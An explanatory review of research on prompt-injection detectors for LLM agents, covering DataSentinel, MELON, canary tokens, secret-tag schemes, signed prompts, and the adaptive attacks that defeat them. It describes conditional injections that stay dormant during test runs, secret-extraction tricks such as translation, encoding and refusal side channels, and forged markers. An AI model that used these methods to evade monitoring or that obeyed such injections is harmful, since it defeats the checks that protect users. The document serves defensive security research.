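Attack success is the backend model's average score on the attacker's task, with a score of zero whenever the detector stops the text. It therefore depends partly on how well the model does the task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% on sentiment when asked directly, so 88.8% is close to the most an attacker could expect. The summarising scores are low partly because they measure word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary shares only some of its words.

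On the first six tasks, the detector barely reduced the attack's success. The pattern was similar with the other backend models, although the attack was less effective on them to begin with. With the detector in place, the attack's highest scores were 72.8% on GPT-4.1, 71.3% on DeepSeek-R1 and 53.0% on Llama 4 Scout.

Summarising was the exception, and it was also the task that DataSentinel's developers had used to train the detection model, which suggests that training helps when an attack resembles the training examples. Choudhary and colleagues describe the 53.5% detection rate as hardly better than chance, which is too harsh, because a coin toss would also flag half of all clean texts, while DataSentinel flagged one in 700. Still, if each attempt has an independent 46.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends two emails will get at least one past the detector 71% of the time.

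### Did the training help?

Choudhary and colleagues also ran the untrained Mistral-7B on the same texts, and concluded that DataSentinel's training did not make the detector more robust. The averages over the seven tasks allow a more favourable reading. They show how often each model returned the key:

| Text | Untrained Mistral-7B | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12% | 99.9% |
| Combined Attack | 2.3% | 0% |
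| DataFlip | 8.1% | 86.7% |

A good detection model would return the key for nearly all clean texts and almost no contaminated ones. The untrained model missed few attacks, but only because it rarely returned the key for any text and so flagged nearly everything. Training made the model very effective against ordinary attacks but also left it open to DataFlip, which is the trade-off the formula describes.

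A "clean" verdict from DataSentinel is therefore weak evidence that an email contains no adaptive attack. If one email in 1,000 contains DataFlip, an email that passes the check still has about a one in 1,150 chance of containing it.

Limiting attempts wouldn't help much either. Guessing a stack canary takes many requests, but DataFlip is a single handwritten text that usually works the first time. Attackers who want to improve it can also test changes privately, because DataSentinel's detection model is public.

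The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. Each contaminated text consisted entirely of the attack, whereas a real attacker might surround it with ordinary writing in an email to avoid suspicion. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this design makes the attack more effective and easier for a person to notice. The injected tasks were also harmless, and a backend model might refuse to forward private mail even if it would classify a sentence. Such refusals would lower the attack's success but not the detector's false-negative rate.

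The experiment understates the danger in one respect, because Choudhary and colleagues wrote DataFlip by hand and didn't refine it with an automated search. They suggest that attackers could search for wording that makes the detection model more likely to return the key and the backend model more likely to do the attacker's task. Nasr and colleagues, who tested 12 defences, also got past DataSentinel with their own attacks.

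The backend models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may resist injected instructions better. That would protect users directly, but it wouldn't fix the detector. Replacing Mistral-7B with a more resistant detection model would raise ε1, because the model would return the key even when the text contained an ordinary injection.

DataFlip also raises a doubt about CanaryRAG, because a conditional instruction is an obvious way to hide the canary tokens in the first run but not in the second. The adaptive attacks that Xie and colleagues describe didn't use a conditional instruction, so CanaryRAG's detection rates of about 95% may not hold against attacks that do. CanaryRAG has one advantage over DataSentinel because its second model wasn't trained to follow injected instructions.

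### Possible repairs

Keeping the wording of the test instruction secret might stop the existing version of DataFlip, which refers to that wording. But Choudhary and colleagues argue that an attacker could write a condition that doesn't depend on it. The test has a fixed answer that the defender chose in advance, while the answer to a real task, such as summarising an email, depends on the text. A capable model can recognise this difference from a general description. They didn't test such an attack, but a secure keyed detector shouldn't rely on a secret design anyway.

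A harder test would fail for a similar reason. If the defender asked for the key backwards, the injected instruction would only have to make the model follow the defender's request. Putting the test and the user's task in the same prompt would remove the difference between the two runs, but the model could then do the attacker's task and also return the key.

Developers could also add attacks like DataFlip to the training examples. Choudhary and colleagues expect this to help little, because an attacker can express the same condition in countless ways. Every trained detector has this problem, but they argue that it is worse for known-answer detection because its training goals conflict. The model should follow injected instructions in general but not those that lead it to the key, and an attacker can make the connection to the key hard to see.

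They argue for this but didn't test it by retraining DataSentinel on their attack. Some indirect evidence supports them. They note that DataFlip's conditional structure resembles handwritten attacks in the original DataSentinel study, which reported that the detector handled adaptive attacks well. If the resemblance is close, changing the wording was enough to turn a failed attack into one that usually works.

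Another proposal is to check parts of a text separately. DataFlip wraps an ordinary malicious instruction in a condition, so a fragment containing only that instruction should set off the alarm. But the defender doesn't know where the fragment begins or ends. A 500-word email contains 125,250 unbroken sequences of words, and each check requires a run of the detection model. At DataSentinel's false-positive rate of one in 700, checking 1,000 fragments of a harmless email would raise at least one false alarm about three-quarters of the time, if the errors were independent. An attacker could also write the malicious instruction so that no fragment works alone.

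Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a robust detector can't require the detection model to follow injected instructions. Without that requirement, the model becomes an ordinary classifier that labels a text clean or contaminated. This removes the shortcut that DataFlip uses, but Willison's objection applies again, because the text can include instructions about which label to give. Choudhary and colleagues believe a classifier would be harder to fool, but they didn't test one against adaptive attacks. They also report that known-answer detection has done much better than classifiers against ordinary attacks, so a developer who switched to a classifier might catch fewer of those.

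They would prefer a detector that examines how the model arrived at its answer. The key looks the same whether the model followed the test instruction or the email, but the model's internal activity might show which part of the prompt led to it. They suggest this for future research and don't present a working version.

Choudhary and colleagues say known-answer detection fails because it judges the model by its output alone. But the receiver of a message authentication code also checks only a final value, and that check is secure because no message can change how the receiver uses the key. A defender could therefore also try to keep the attacker's text away from the step that uses the secret, as checks outside the model do.

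## Do hidden test runs survive attackers who adapt?

MELON, a detector for AI agents, moves part of the check outside the model. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or making payments. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and a program compares the actions the agent proposes in the two runs. The agent still reads the attacker's text in both runs.

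Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from an observation about successful injections. An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for, but once an injection has taken over, it depends mostly on the injected text:

P(A | T, H, O) ≈ P(A | O)

Here A is the agent's next action, T is the user's task, H is the agent's earlier actions, and O is everything the tools have returned, including the injection. If the agent proposes the same action without seeing the user's task, the task probably wasn't the reason for it.

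### How the second run works

An agent uses a tool by writing a tool call, which names the tool and gives details such as an email's recipient. At each step of a task, MELON does the following:

1. In the normal run, the agent reads the user's request, its own earlier actions and the tools' outputs, and proposes its next calls. The system holds these calls back.
2. In the masked run, the same model receives the tools' outputs with a neutral task in place of the user's request. The neutral task is to summarise the text, after following any instructions in it.
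3. A program adds the masked run's calls to a list that it keeps for the whole task.
4. The program compares each call from the normal run with every call on the list. If two are similar enough, it stops the agent. Otherwise the calls go ahead.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check the inbox and tell Anna whether Friday works. The normal run proposes an email to Anna. The masked run reads the same inbox but only has to summarise it, so it proposes no tool calls, and the email goes out.

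Suppose the inbox also contains a stranger's message telling the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. If the injection works, the normal and masked runs both propose an email to that address, so the program stops the agent. If the injection works only in the masked run, the calls don't match and the assistant can still answer Anna.

The program needs a list because the two runs can reach the malicious call at different times. The normal run might answer Anna first, while the masked run has no other task. To allow for differences in wording, the program converts each call into a vector that represents its meaning, and treats two calls as a match if their similarity is above 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients.

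### The original results

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON against four ready-made attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections to make 629 attack cases. MELON cut the attacks' average success rate from 16.1% to 0.24% with GPT-4o, from 15.8% to 0.95% with o3-mini, and from 28.5% to 1.27% with Llama-3.3-70B.

MELON roughly doubled the number of model calls and interrupted legitimate work. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 68% of tasks with MELON and 80% without it. The detector flagged nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to act on instructions in outside text, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, because the agent would be following unchecked instructions. That may be true, but the agent still fails to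 do what the user asked.

In 48 of 66 attacks that MELON missed, the attacker needed only a written reply, such as one persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no malicious call to compare. In another ten, the normal run reused information it already had, while the masked run made a new call to fetch it. These gaps exist even if the attacker doesn't know about MELON.

### What is secret in MELON

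MELON has no random key. An attacker might not know that it does a second run or how the neutral task is worded, but Zhu and colleagues published both and didn't present either as a secret. Nasr and colleagues still group MELON with DataSentinel as "secret-knowledge" defences, because they think MELON implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the hidden prompt.

By Kerckhoffs's principle, a tester should assume the attacker knows the test procedure. The test's wording is closer to a secret key, because each defender could write a different version. But the attacker may not need to know the exact wording, since any neutral task differs from the user's request.

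### The attackers

In their October 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues used automated search and human participants against MELON, and reinforcement learning against DataSentinel. All three kinds of attacker probed the defended system repeatedly.

The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts. It received the target's outputs, along with another model's score from 1 to 10 for each attempt, which could show progress even when the attempt failed. It could make up to 800 queries per case. Nasr and colleagues ran it against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B both without information about the defence and with full knowledge of the MELON paper and its implementation.

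The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which few real attackers could do, but they didn't know which defences were in place.

The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that Nasr and colleagues trained to produce successful injections. It received the method section of the DataSentinel paper and could see the defended system's outputs. Its training score also depended on how likely the detection model was to return the secret key. An outsider wouldn't normally see that probability, but could calculate it by running a private copy of DataSentinel's public model with their own key.

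### The results against MELON

The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON, and in 95% with full information. With that information, it quickly found injected text that instructs the model to take the malicious action unless it is only summarising a file. The normal run then makes the malicious call and the masked run doesn't, so the program finds no match.

DataFlip, the attack on known-answer detection, uses a similar condition to make the secret key appear in the test, whereas the attack on MELON keeps the malicious call out of it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections, points out more generally that a conditional injection stays inactive in any test that doesn't meet its condition.

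Nasr and colleagues also report results for three other models. The search figures below appear to be for the informed attacker, since the Llama figure is 95%. The last two columns give the median number of queries before the first success, excluding attacks that never succeeded.

| Model | Search success, no defence | Search success, MELON | Queries, no defence | Queries, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
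| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 95% | 14 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 89% | 13 | 20 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 96% | 84% | 37 | 77 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 71% | 58 | 110 |

MELON lowered attackers' success rate by 4 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest rate with MELON, mostly because the model itself was harder to attack. MELON also roughly doubled the queries attackers needed on two of the models, which would matter more if the system limited failed attempts.

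The competition results support the same conclusion. Participants produced 69 successful injections against MELON, but on most models a smaller share of attempts succeeded with MELON than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. On GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, it rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. These figures come from a single combination of user task and attack goal.

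### How much did secrecy add?

On Llama, the search attack always succeeded without a defence. MELON stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it but only 5% when the attacker did, so about four-fifths of its protection (19 of the 24 percentage points) depended on the attacker not knowing.

This estimate is rough because the test set had only 80 cases and, according to Nasr and colleagues, results vary considerably from one search to the next. Llama may also be an unfavourable example for MELON. A ready-made attack succeeded 23% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' test, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured less than 3% for each of their four attacks on the same model. The two studies used different sets of cases, and their versions of MELON may have differed too.

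The 19 points also reflect two kinds of knowledge, because the informed attacker knew both the design and the wording of the neutral task. To measure how much keeping the wording secret helps, a tester would have to give the attacker the design and then write a new neutral task. Nasr and colleagues don't report such a test.

The 76% result shows a weakness that secrecy couldn't hide. Nasr and colleagues say that the search found, by chance, texts that caused the malicious call only in the normal run. They don't explain in detail why those texts worked, but one likely reason is that an injection can build on the user's request. Suppose the user asks who is attending a meeting, and the calendar entry says that the assistant must email an organiser before it can show the list. In the normal run, sending the email looks like a step towards answering the user. In the masked run, the user's request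 is missing, so the model is less likely to send the email.

Such an injection breaks the assumption behind MELON. The malicious action depends on the user's request, so it can disappear when the request is removed. An attacker can discover this by trial and error without knowing that a second run exists.

### An injection that resembles the user's task

Nasr and colleagues found a related weakness in DataSentinel's known-answer test. In their experiments, the user asked the backend model to do one of two tasks, detecting spam or judging whether a text is positive or negative. The attacker had to add text that made the model do the other task and also got past the detector.

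The trained attacker bypassed the detector in every case, and the backend model carried out the attacker's instructions on both tasks with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence. Early in training, the attacker proposed simple injections that failed. It then found a few that partly worked and refined them quickly.

In one successful attack, the user asked whether a text was positive or negative. The attacker added text that described the job as detecting spam and presented the sentiment as a clue. The attacker thus made the user's question part of a new task without telling the model to abandon the original one, and the answer was still a short label.

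An injection of this kind doesn't have to disturb the test. The backend model is already classifying a text, so a description of how to classify it seems relevant. The detection model has only been told to repeat a key, which it can do without deciding what counts as spam. In the formula for known-answer detection, DataFlip exploits ε2, the chance that the detection model follows the injected instruction. The redefinition attack probably works by raising ε1, the chance that the detection model follows the test instruction despite the injection. Nasr and colleagues didn't measure ε1 and ε2 separately.

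A longer key wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't have to mention the key or the test. But the experiment doesn't show how much secrecy contributed, because it didn't test an attacker who knew nothing about DataSentinel for comparison. The two tasks were also unusually similar. Turning a request to judge a review into an instruction to forward private mail would require a much larger change, which the detection model might flag.

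The results for MELON and DataSentinel shouldn't be used to rank the two detectors. The MELON figures are the share of AgentDojo cases in which an agent carried out a malicious action, while the DataSentinel figure is a model's accuracy at classifying text in another benchmark, OpenPromptInjection. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing their results across defences.

### Would changing the hidden task help?

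A defender could change MELON's neutral task regularly, like a secret key, without losing much protection against ready-made attacks. Zhu and colleagues tried a reworded version and three different tasks (judging sentiment, checking grammar and translating), and the success rate of their strongest ready-made attack stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%.

It would be less effective against a conditional injection, in which the attacker makes the malicious action depend on the user's request instead of naming the hidden task. In one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker instructed the model to send the malicious email if the task was to list a meeting's participants, and a harmless email to a different address otherwise. The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask, but a calendar entry or an invoice makes some requests much more likely than others.

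Zhu and colleagues also propose using several neutral tasks at once. The system would make n masked runs, measure how similar each is to the normal run on a scale from 0 to 1, and raise an alarm if the average is above a threshold θ. If the runs are independent and the expected similarity for an attack, μ, is above θ, then

probability of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, this inequality limits the chance of a miss to about one in 3,000. But an attacker who makes the malicious action depend on the user's request can push μ below θ. At μ = 0.3, the same inequality limits the chance of an alarm to about one in 3,000, so extra runs make a miss more likely. The defender would also have to do 100 extra runs at every step.

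### Later tests

The paper by Zhu and colleagues came out before these attacks and doesn't address them, but other researchers tested both detectors again in 2026.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, argue that the attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues are hard to reproduce because people often helped produce them. This criticism applies less to the MELON search, which was automated. AutoDojo's attacker is not told which defence is in place, and receives only the number of its injections that succeed. It makes six rounds of improvements, and each injection has to work for several user requests.

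*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested MELON against this attacker on three older models. The attacker succeeded 3.1% to 4.6% of the time, compared with 37% to 53% without a defence. In the earlier study, the success rate against MELON was 76%, but that attacker had far more attempts and could tailor its text to a single request. Those conditions make it easier to write an injection that builds on the user's request.

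MELON also left the agents barely usable. When there was no attack, they completed 5% to 12% of tasks with MELON and 37% to 65% without it. The benchmark, AgentDyn, contains more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, and some require the agent to follow instructions in an email. Stopping an agent so often also prevents attacks, so the low attack success rates are weak evidence that MELON can distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

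*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both detectors on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using three benchmarks: AppWorld for personal assistants, VitaBench for customer service, and Terminal-Bench for command-line work. An attacker model refined each injection over up to 12 rounds.

| Measure | Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | None | 50.0% | 45.9% | 44.4% |
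| | DataSentinel | 41.7% | 43.5% | 28.9% |
| | MELON | 35.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% |
| Task score without an attack | None | 82.5% | 96.0% | 82.2% |
| | DataSentinel | 77.1% | 92.5% | 73.3% |
| | MELON | 65.1% | 88.5% | 66.7% |

MELON reduced attack success by 29% to 44%, and DataSentinel reduced it by 5% to 35%. In every test, more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. MELON used about 1.7 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an undefended agent, while DataSentinel used about 5% more.

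Many of the attacks altered an action the user had requested, for example by changing the amount of a payment, instead of adding a new one. Wang and colleagues found that on AppWorld these attacks generally succeeded more often than attacks that added an action. They are a particular problem for MELON because the masked run has no request to make a payment, so it may never produce a matching call.

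## Can a language model keep a detector's secret?

Canary token checks and known-answer detection both put a secret string into a language model's prompt. Some applications also put random tags around outside text to show the model where that text begins and ends. These methods work only if the model reads the string or tags, which can then affect what it writes.

A language model has no equivalent of the operating system rule that lets a program use a password file but stops the user from opening it. The application sends the model the system prompt, the user's messages and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, with labels for the role of each part. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points out that these labels are conventions that a model learns to follow in training. An instruction never to reveal a string is more text in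 the same sequence, and it competes with the attacker's text to influence the answer.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* examined how a protective instruction and an attacker's request compete for a model's attention (the weights that set how much each earlier token affects the next one). In successful attacks, attention moved from the instruction to the request early in the answer.

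A model can reveal a secret verbatim, in encoded form, or in pieces. It can also behave differently depending on the secret, which can let an observer work out what the secret is. A program that searches the output for the secret string catches only verbatim copies.

### The 2024 contest

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams protected a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. A defence could combine instructions to the model, a program that edited its answers, and a second language model that edited them again. The organisers accepted 44 defences that left the model useful for ordinary requests. Other teams then attacked them in 137,063 chats.

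Attackers got past every defence at least once, but only 4% of chats ended with a correct guess, and 30 of the 65 attacking teams never extracted a secret. Persistence seems to have helped. Attackers succeeded in about 3% of chats where they sent one message and about 11% of chats where they sent four to seven. However, they may have kept going mainly when a chat looked promising.

The best defences removed the secret and its simple variants from answers, changed the capitalisation, and planted decoy secrets in the prompt. One winning team had the model repeat a word for each character of the secret, and the number of repeats showed whether the character was a digit, a lowercase letter or an uppercase letter. Another team collected the decoys one at a time, telling the model to ignore those already found, until it revealed the real secret.

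### Secrets in newer models

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Each system prompt contained the same random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, tried to extract the string by chatting with the model. It succeeded with 296 models, or 86% of those tested, and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio.

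Most of the models leaked the secret easily. A single request to translate the instructions into French worked on 116 models, and a request to rewrite them in simpler English worked on another 67. The agent tried French first and then moved on to the models that were left, so these numbers don't show that French works best.

The newest models from the leading companies did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among those that never printed the string, while Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash printed it. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5 never printed it but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did. About 2,700 further conversations, mostly with the models that had not yet printed the string, produced only one more leak.

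This is good evidence that models have become harder to trick into reciting a secret, but weaker evidence that they can keep one, because the test used only one kind of attacker and counted a leak only when the model reproduced the whole string exactly.

Deployed applications have done no better than the average model in that test. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* covered 1,200 applications, and 1,064 of them leaked their system prompts. About 52% of those that leaked had instructions against disclosure. Such instructions often fail, but the figure doesn't show whether they help, because nobody knows how many of the applications that didn't leak also had them.

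### Defences under sustained attack

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how long various defences could protect three credentials in a system prompt. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. Their attacker was a language model that wrote ten messages per round and built on the most successful ones.

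The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Five defences, including security rules in the prompt and a filter on incoming messages, each failed almost completely between rounds 39 and 277. With the defence that lasted longest, the model had leaked only a phrase of its instructions after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made that defence look safe.

Each defence relying on the model that Deep and colleagues tested individually eventually broke. A combination of defences leaked only fragments of the prompt in 5,000 attacks, and never a whole credential, so their conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke holds only for the defences tested individually.

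A program that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the scoring also looked for literal text, so it would have missed any encoded secret that got past the program. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding can defeat both the program and the scoring.

They also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to print all three credentials in one answer. Each model also powered its own attacker, so the difference may partly reflect how well each one attacks.

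### Disclosure without printing the secret

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether a personal assistant that held a random nine-digit Social Security number would leak it in encoded form. An injected instruction told the assistant to write each digit as a number of exclamation marks. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model disclosed it in 350 direct requests.

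A search for the number would have worked much better on Claude than on Gemini, because Claude wrote the number out in plain digits before encoding it in 69 of the 70 trials, and Gemini never did.

Fairoze and colleagues also recovered secrets without any injected instruction. They told eight models to protect a number, then made ordinary requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length. A model that avoids the protected number leaves a gap in its output. They measured this avoidance as

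suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10^−N

where P(secret) is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that equal the secret. The value is 0 if the secret appears as often as chance would predict and 1 if it never appears.

Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models to guess the secret from such outputs, then tested them on secrets they had not seen. With the best combination of requests and guessing method, they recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did no better than chance on GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. With eight-digit secrets, they recovered at most 41% of the digits, compared with 10% for random guessing.

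Stronger instructions to protect the secret number made it easier to infer from Claude Opus 4.6. Guesses were no better than chance when the instruction was brief, but they got 64% of the digits right when the model was given a long, emphatic policy. A model can therefore become better at refusing to print a secret while revealing more about it in other ways.

This method probably wouldn't recover a detector's key if the key were a long random string of letters and digits. Such a string almost never appears in ordinary output, so an attacker would learn nothing from its absence. Fairoze and colleagues tested only numbers of up to eight digits in these experiments.

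A key made of ordinary words would be riskier. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word and asked for a story that didn't mention or hint at it. A reader model then picked which of two stories went with a given word. It chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the writers were told to avoid anything associated with the word, the reader usually did much worse than chance, which still helps an attacker, who can reverse its answers. Short jokes revealed nothing, probably because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was.

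A model's refusals can reveal its secret even when the secret is a random string. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues asked three models to repeat lists of three-character strings. When a list included the first three characters of the secret, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 of 20 times and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 8 times. Neither refused any of the 20 lists without a fragment of the secret. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated every list.

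An attacker could use these refusals much like the crashes in the byte-by-byte attack on stack canaries. There are about 5 × 10^28 possible strings of 16 letters and digits, but only 238,328 of three characters, which would fit into about 9,500 lists of 25. Because the models refused only about half the time, the attacker would have to repeat the lists and then join the fragments. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested one known fragment and did not reconstruct a whole secret this way.

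### What a leak costs

An attacker who knows a canary token can tell the model to leave out that exact string. This is more reliable than asking it to leave out anything odd, but the gain may be small, since attackers can often avoid the token without knowing what it is.

In known-answer detection, an attacker who knows the test answer can write it into the malicious text and tell the model to repeat it. The detector then finds the expected string in the model's output and labels the text clean. The DataFlip attack achieves this without a leaked answer by telling the model to copy the answer from its own prompt.

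A tag loses most of its value once the attacker knows it, because malicious text can then copy the tag and appear to come from a trusted part of the prompt. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested malicious text that imitates the punctuation used to structure data for a model, when no random string protects that punctuation. The attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33% to 100% of the time on web pages, depending on the model. An attacker who has learned the whole of a random tag is in a similar position.

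How much damage a leak does also depends on how long the secret stays in use:

| Check | Same secret for everyone | New secret each session | New secret each model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary token | Anyone can remove it from later leaks | The attacker can remove it from later leaks in that session | The old token is useless, but the attacker can still try to avoid the new one |
| Known answer | Anyone can supply it | Malicious text later in the session can supply it | The old answer is useless, but malicious text can still make the model copy the new one |
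| Tag | Anyone can copy it | Malicious text later in the session can copy it | Later text can't use the old tag |

Suppose each message has a 1% chance of extracting the secret. If every user faces the same secret, 1,000 messages from any number of attackers will almost certainly expose it, and all of them can then use it. If the secret changes every session and a session has ten messages, the chance of learning it in time to use it is 1 − 0.99^9, or about 9%. An attacker can open more sessions, but has to extract a new secret in each. If the secret changes at every model call, a leaked value is always out of date.

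Changing the secret tag for each user request may not be enough for an agent, which can call a model many times while handling one request. If the agent sends the tag to an attacker's website in one step and reads a page from that site in the next, the page could contain the tag. The agent would need a new tag for each model call.

Choosing at random from a short list is also weaker than generating a new value. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defence that picks a pair of markers from a list for each request and places them around the user's text. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) notes that this list is public and has only 84 pairs. One pair came up eight times in 100 requests, so a leaked pair would soon be useful again.

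Dorzhiev and Liu's version generates new markers for every request, so a leaked pair is never used again. A direct request to repeat the markers still exposed them in every trial with both versions.

They also found that one disguised attack succeeded 38% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B with the new markers, down from 88%. The new markers' appearance may have caused the drop. It doesn't measure the benefit of discarding leaked markers, because none leaked in those trials and the attacks didn't reuse any. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate fell from 45% to 38%, a drop small enough to be chance.

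### Why keep a secret in a prompt at all?

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, warns developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. This is sound advice for an access key, which a thief can use until someone cancels it. A random string that the application uses for one model call and then discards is different, because it grants no access and is useless after that call.

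Such a string can still be useful if the attacker has to know it before sending the malicious text. This is true of a fresh tag, which the attacker would have to copy into text written before the tag existed, but not of a fresh test answer, because DataFlip works without the attacker knowing the answer.

A leak can also help the defender, because a program can search outputs for tags, test answers and canary tokens that users shouldn't see. This search is least reliable when the model encodes the string, which is another reason to replace secrets on a schedule instead of waiting to detect a leak.

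Decoy credentials can avoid this weakness if the defender watches for their use as well as their appearance in outputs. *PHANTOM* (2026), a study of decoys, describes an earlier version of the idea in which a defender stores fake passwords alongside real ones. A server raises an alarm when someone tries a fake. An attacker can have a model disguise a stolen password in its answer, but must restore the original characters to log in.

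## Can authentication tags separate trusted instructions from injected ones?

Developers can mark trusted instructions with a tag that changes with every request, which attackers can't copy. But a language model may follow an instruction whether or not it has the right tag, while a program that checks message authentication codes rejects every message whose tag is wrong.

### Random strings around the data

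The simplest method marks the untrusted text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes a version in which the application puts a symbol before and after a document and tells the model never to obey anything in between. An attacker who knows the symbol can write a false end marker and put instructions after it. If the marker is a random string, the attacker can't copy it.

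However, attackers don't need an exact copy of the string. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested random strings against attackers who knew the method but not the string, so they made up their own. These attacks succeeded 69% to 100% of the time on GPT-3.5, depending on the injected task, compared with 61% to 84% for a strong ready-made attack with no defence. No program compared the made-up strings with the real ones, so a wrong string didn't automatically block an attack.

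*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found that newer models are just as tolerant of inexact imitations. Attackers who imitated JSON data with dollar signs in place of quotation marks still fooled GPT-5.2 39% of the time, although any JSON parser would have treated the imitation as plain text.

Random strings work much better when a program, not just the model, uses them. Some web agents number the buttons on a page, and the model returns a number to choose what to click. An attacker can post a review containing a fake button with the same number as "Buy Now". The study replaced the numbers with random identifiers. The agent looks up each identifier in its own list, so an invented one doesn't match any button. The attack never succeeded on any of six models unless the attacker had the right identifier. With the right identifier, it succeeded 60% to 100% of the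 time.

The same study added random suffixes to the names of data fields in a complete agent, and attack success fell only from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list, such as an extra transaction in a history that the agent was totalling. The model counted the fake item even though it had the wrong suffix.

### Signed words and signed prompts

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) marks the instruction instead of the data. An encoder model reads only the user's request and replaces any wording that means "delete" with a nonsense word, such as "toeowx". The assistant's model learns, from its prompt or extra training, to turn the nonsense word into the real deletion command and the ordinary word into an error code. An email asking the assistant to delete everything should therefore produce an error.

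The encoder correctly replaced 97% to 100% of the deletion requests, including requests in other languages and hints such as not wanting to see a file any more. Suo tested GPT-4 and a specially trained small model, ChatGLM-6B. Neither issued the deletion command in response to an unsigned instruction, although ChatGLM-6B failed on 27% of the genuine signed requests in one group.

Despite the name, the nonsense word works more like a password than a signature, because "toeowx" is the same whatever the user wants to delete. A real signature depends on the whole message, so it can't be reused on a different one. An attacker might exploit the fixed word by sending an email that changes what a genuine request refers to, for example by claiming that the file has a new name. The email might also get the model to treat "delete" as the secret word. Suo tested only plain, unsigned commands, so the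 0% attack success rate applies to attackers who know nothing about the defence.

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses digital signatures, which require a private key to create but only a public key to verify. The application wraps each part of the prompt in a "fence" that records its source and whether to trust it, and signs the text and these labels together. A separate program verifies every fence before the model reads the prompt, and rejects the whole prompt if any signature is invalid. The prompt also tells the model never to follow instructions inside an untrusted fence.

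Peh tested this with restaurant reviews that contained an instruction to award a score of 100. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the instruction worked in 260 of 300 attempts without fences and in none of 300 with them. The signatures can't explain this result, because the reviews contained no forged fences for the verifying program to reject. Fencing also gave the models clear labels and an explicit rule about them, and Peh didn't test those without signatures. The signature check mattered only in a separate test with one forged fence, which the program rejected. Peh acknowledges that fencing addresses authentication but not interpretation.

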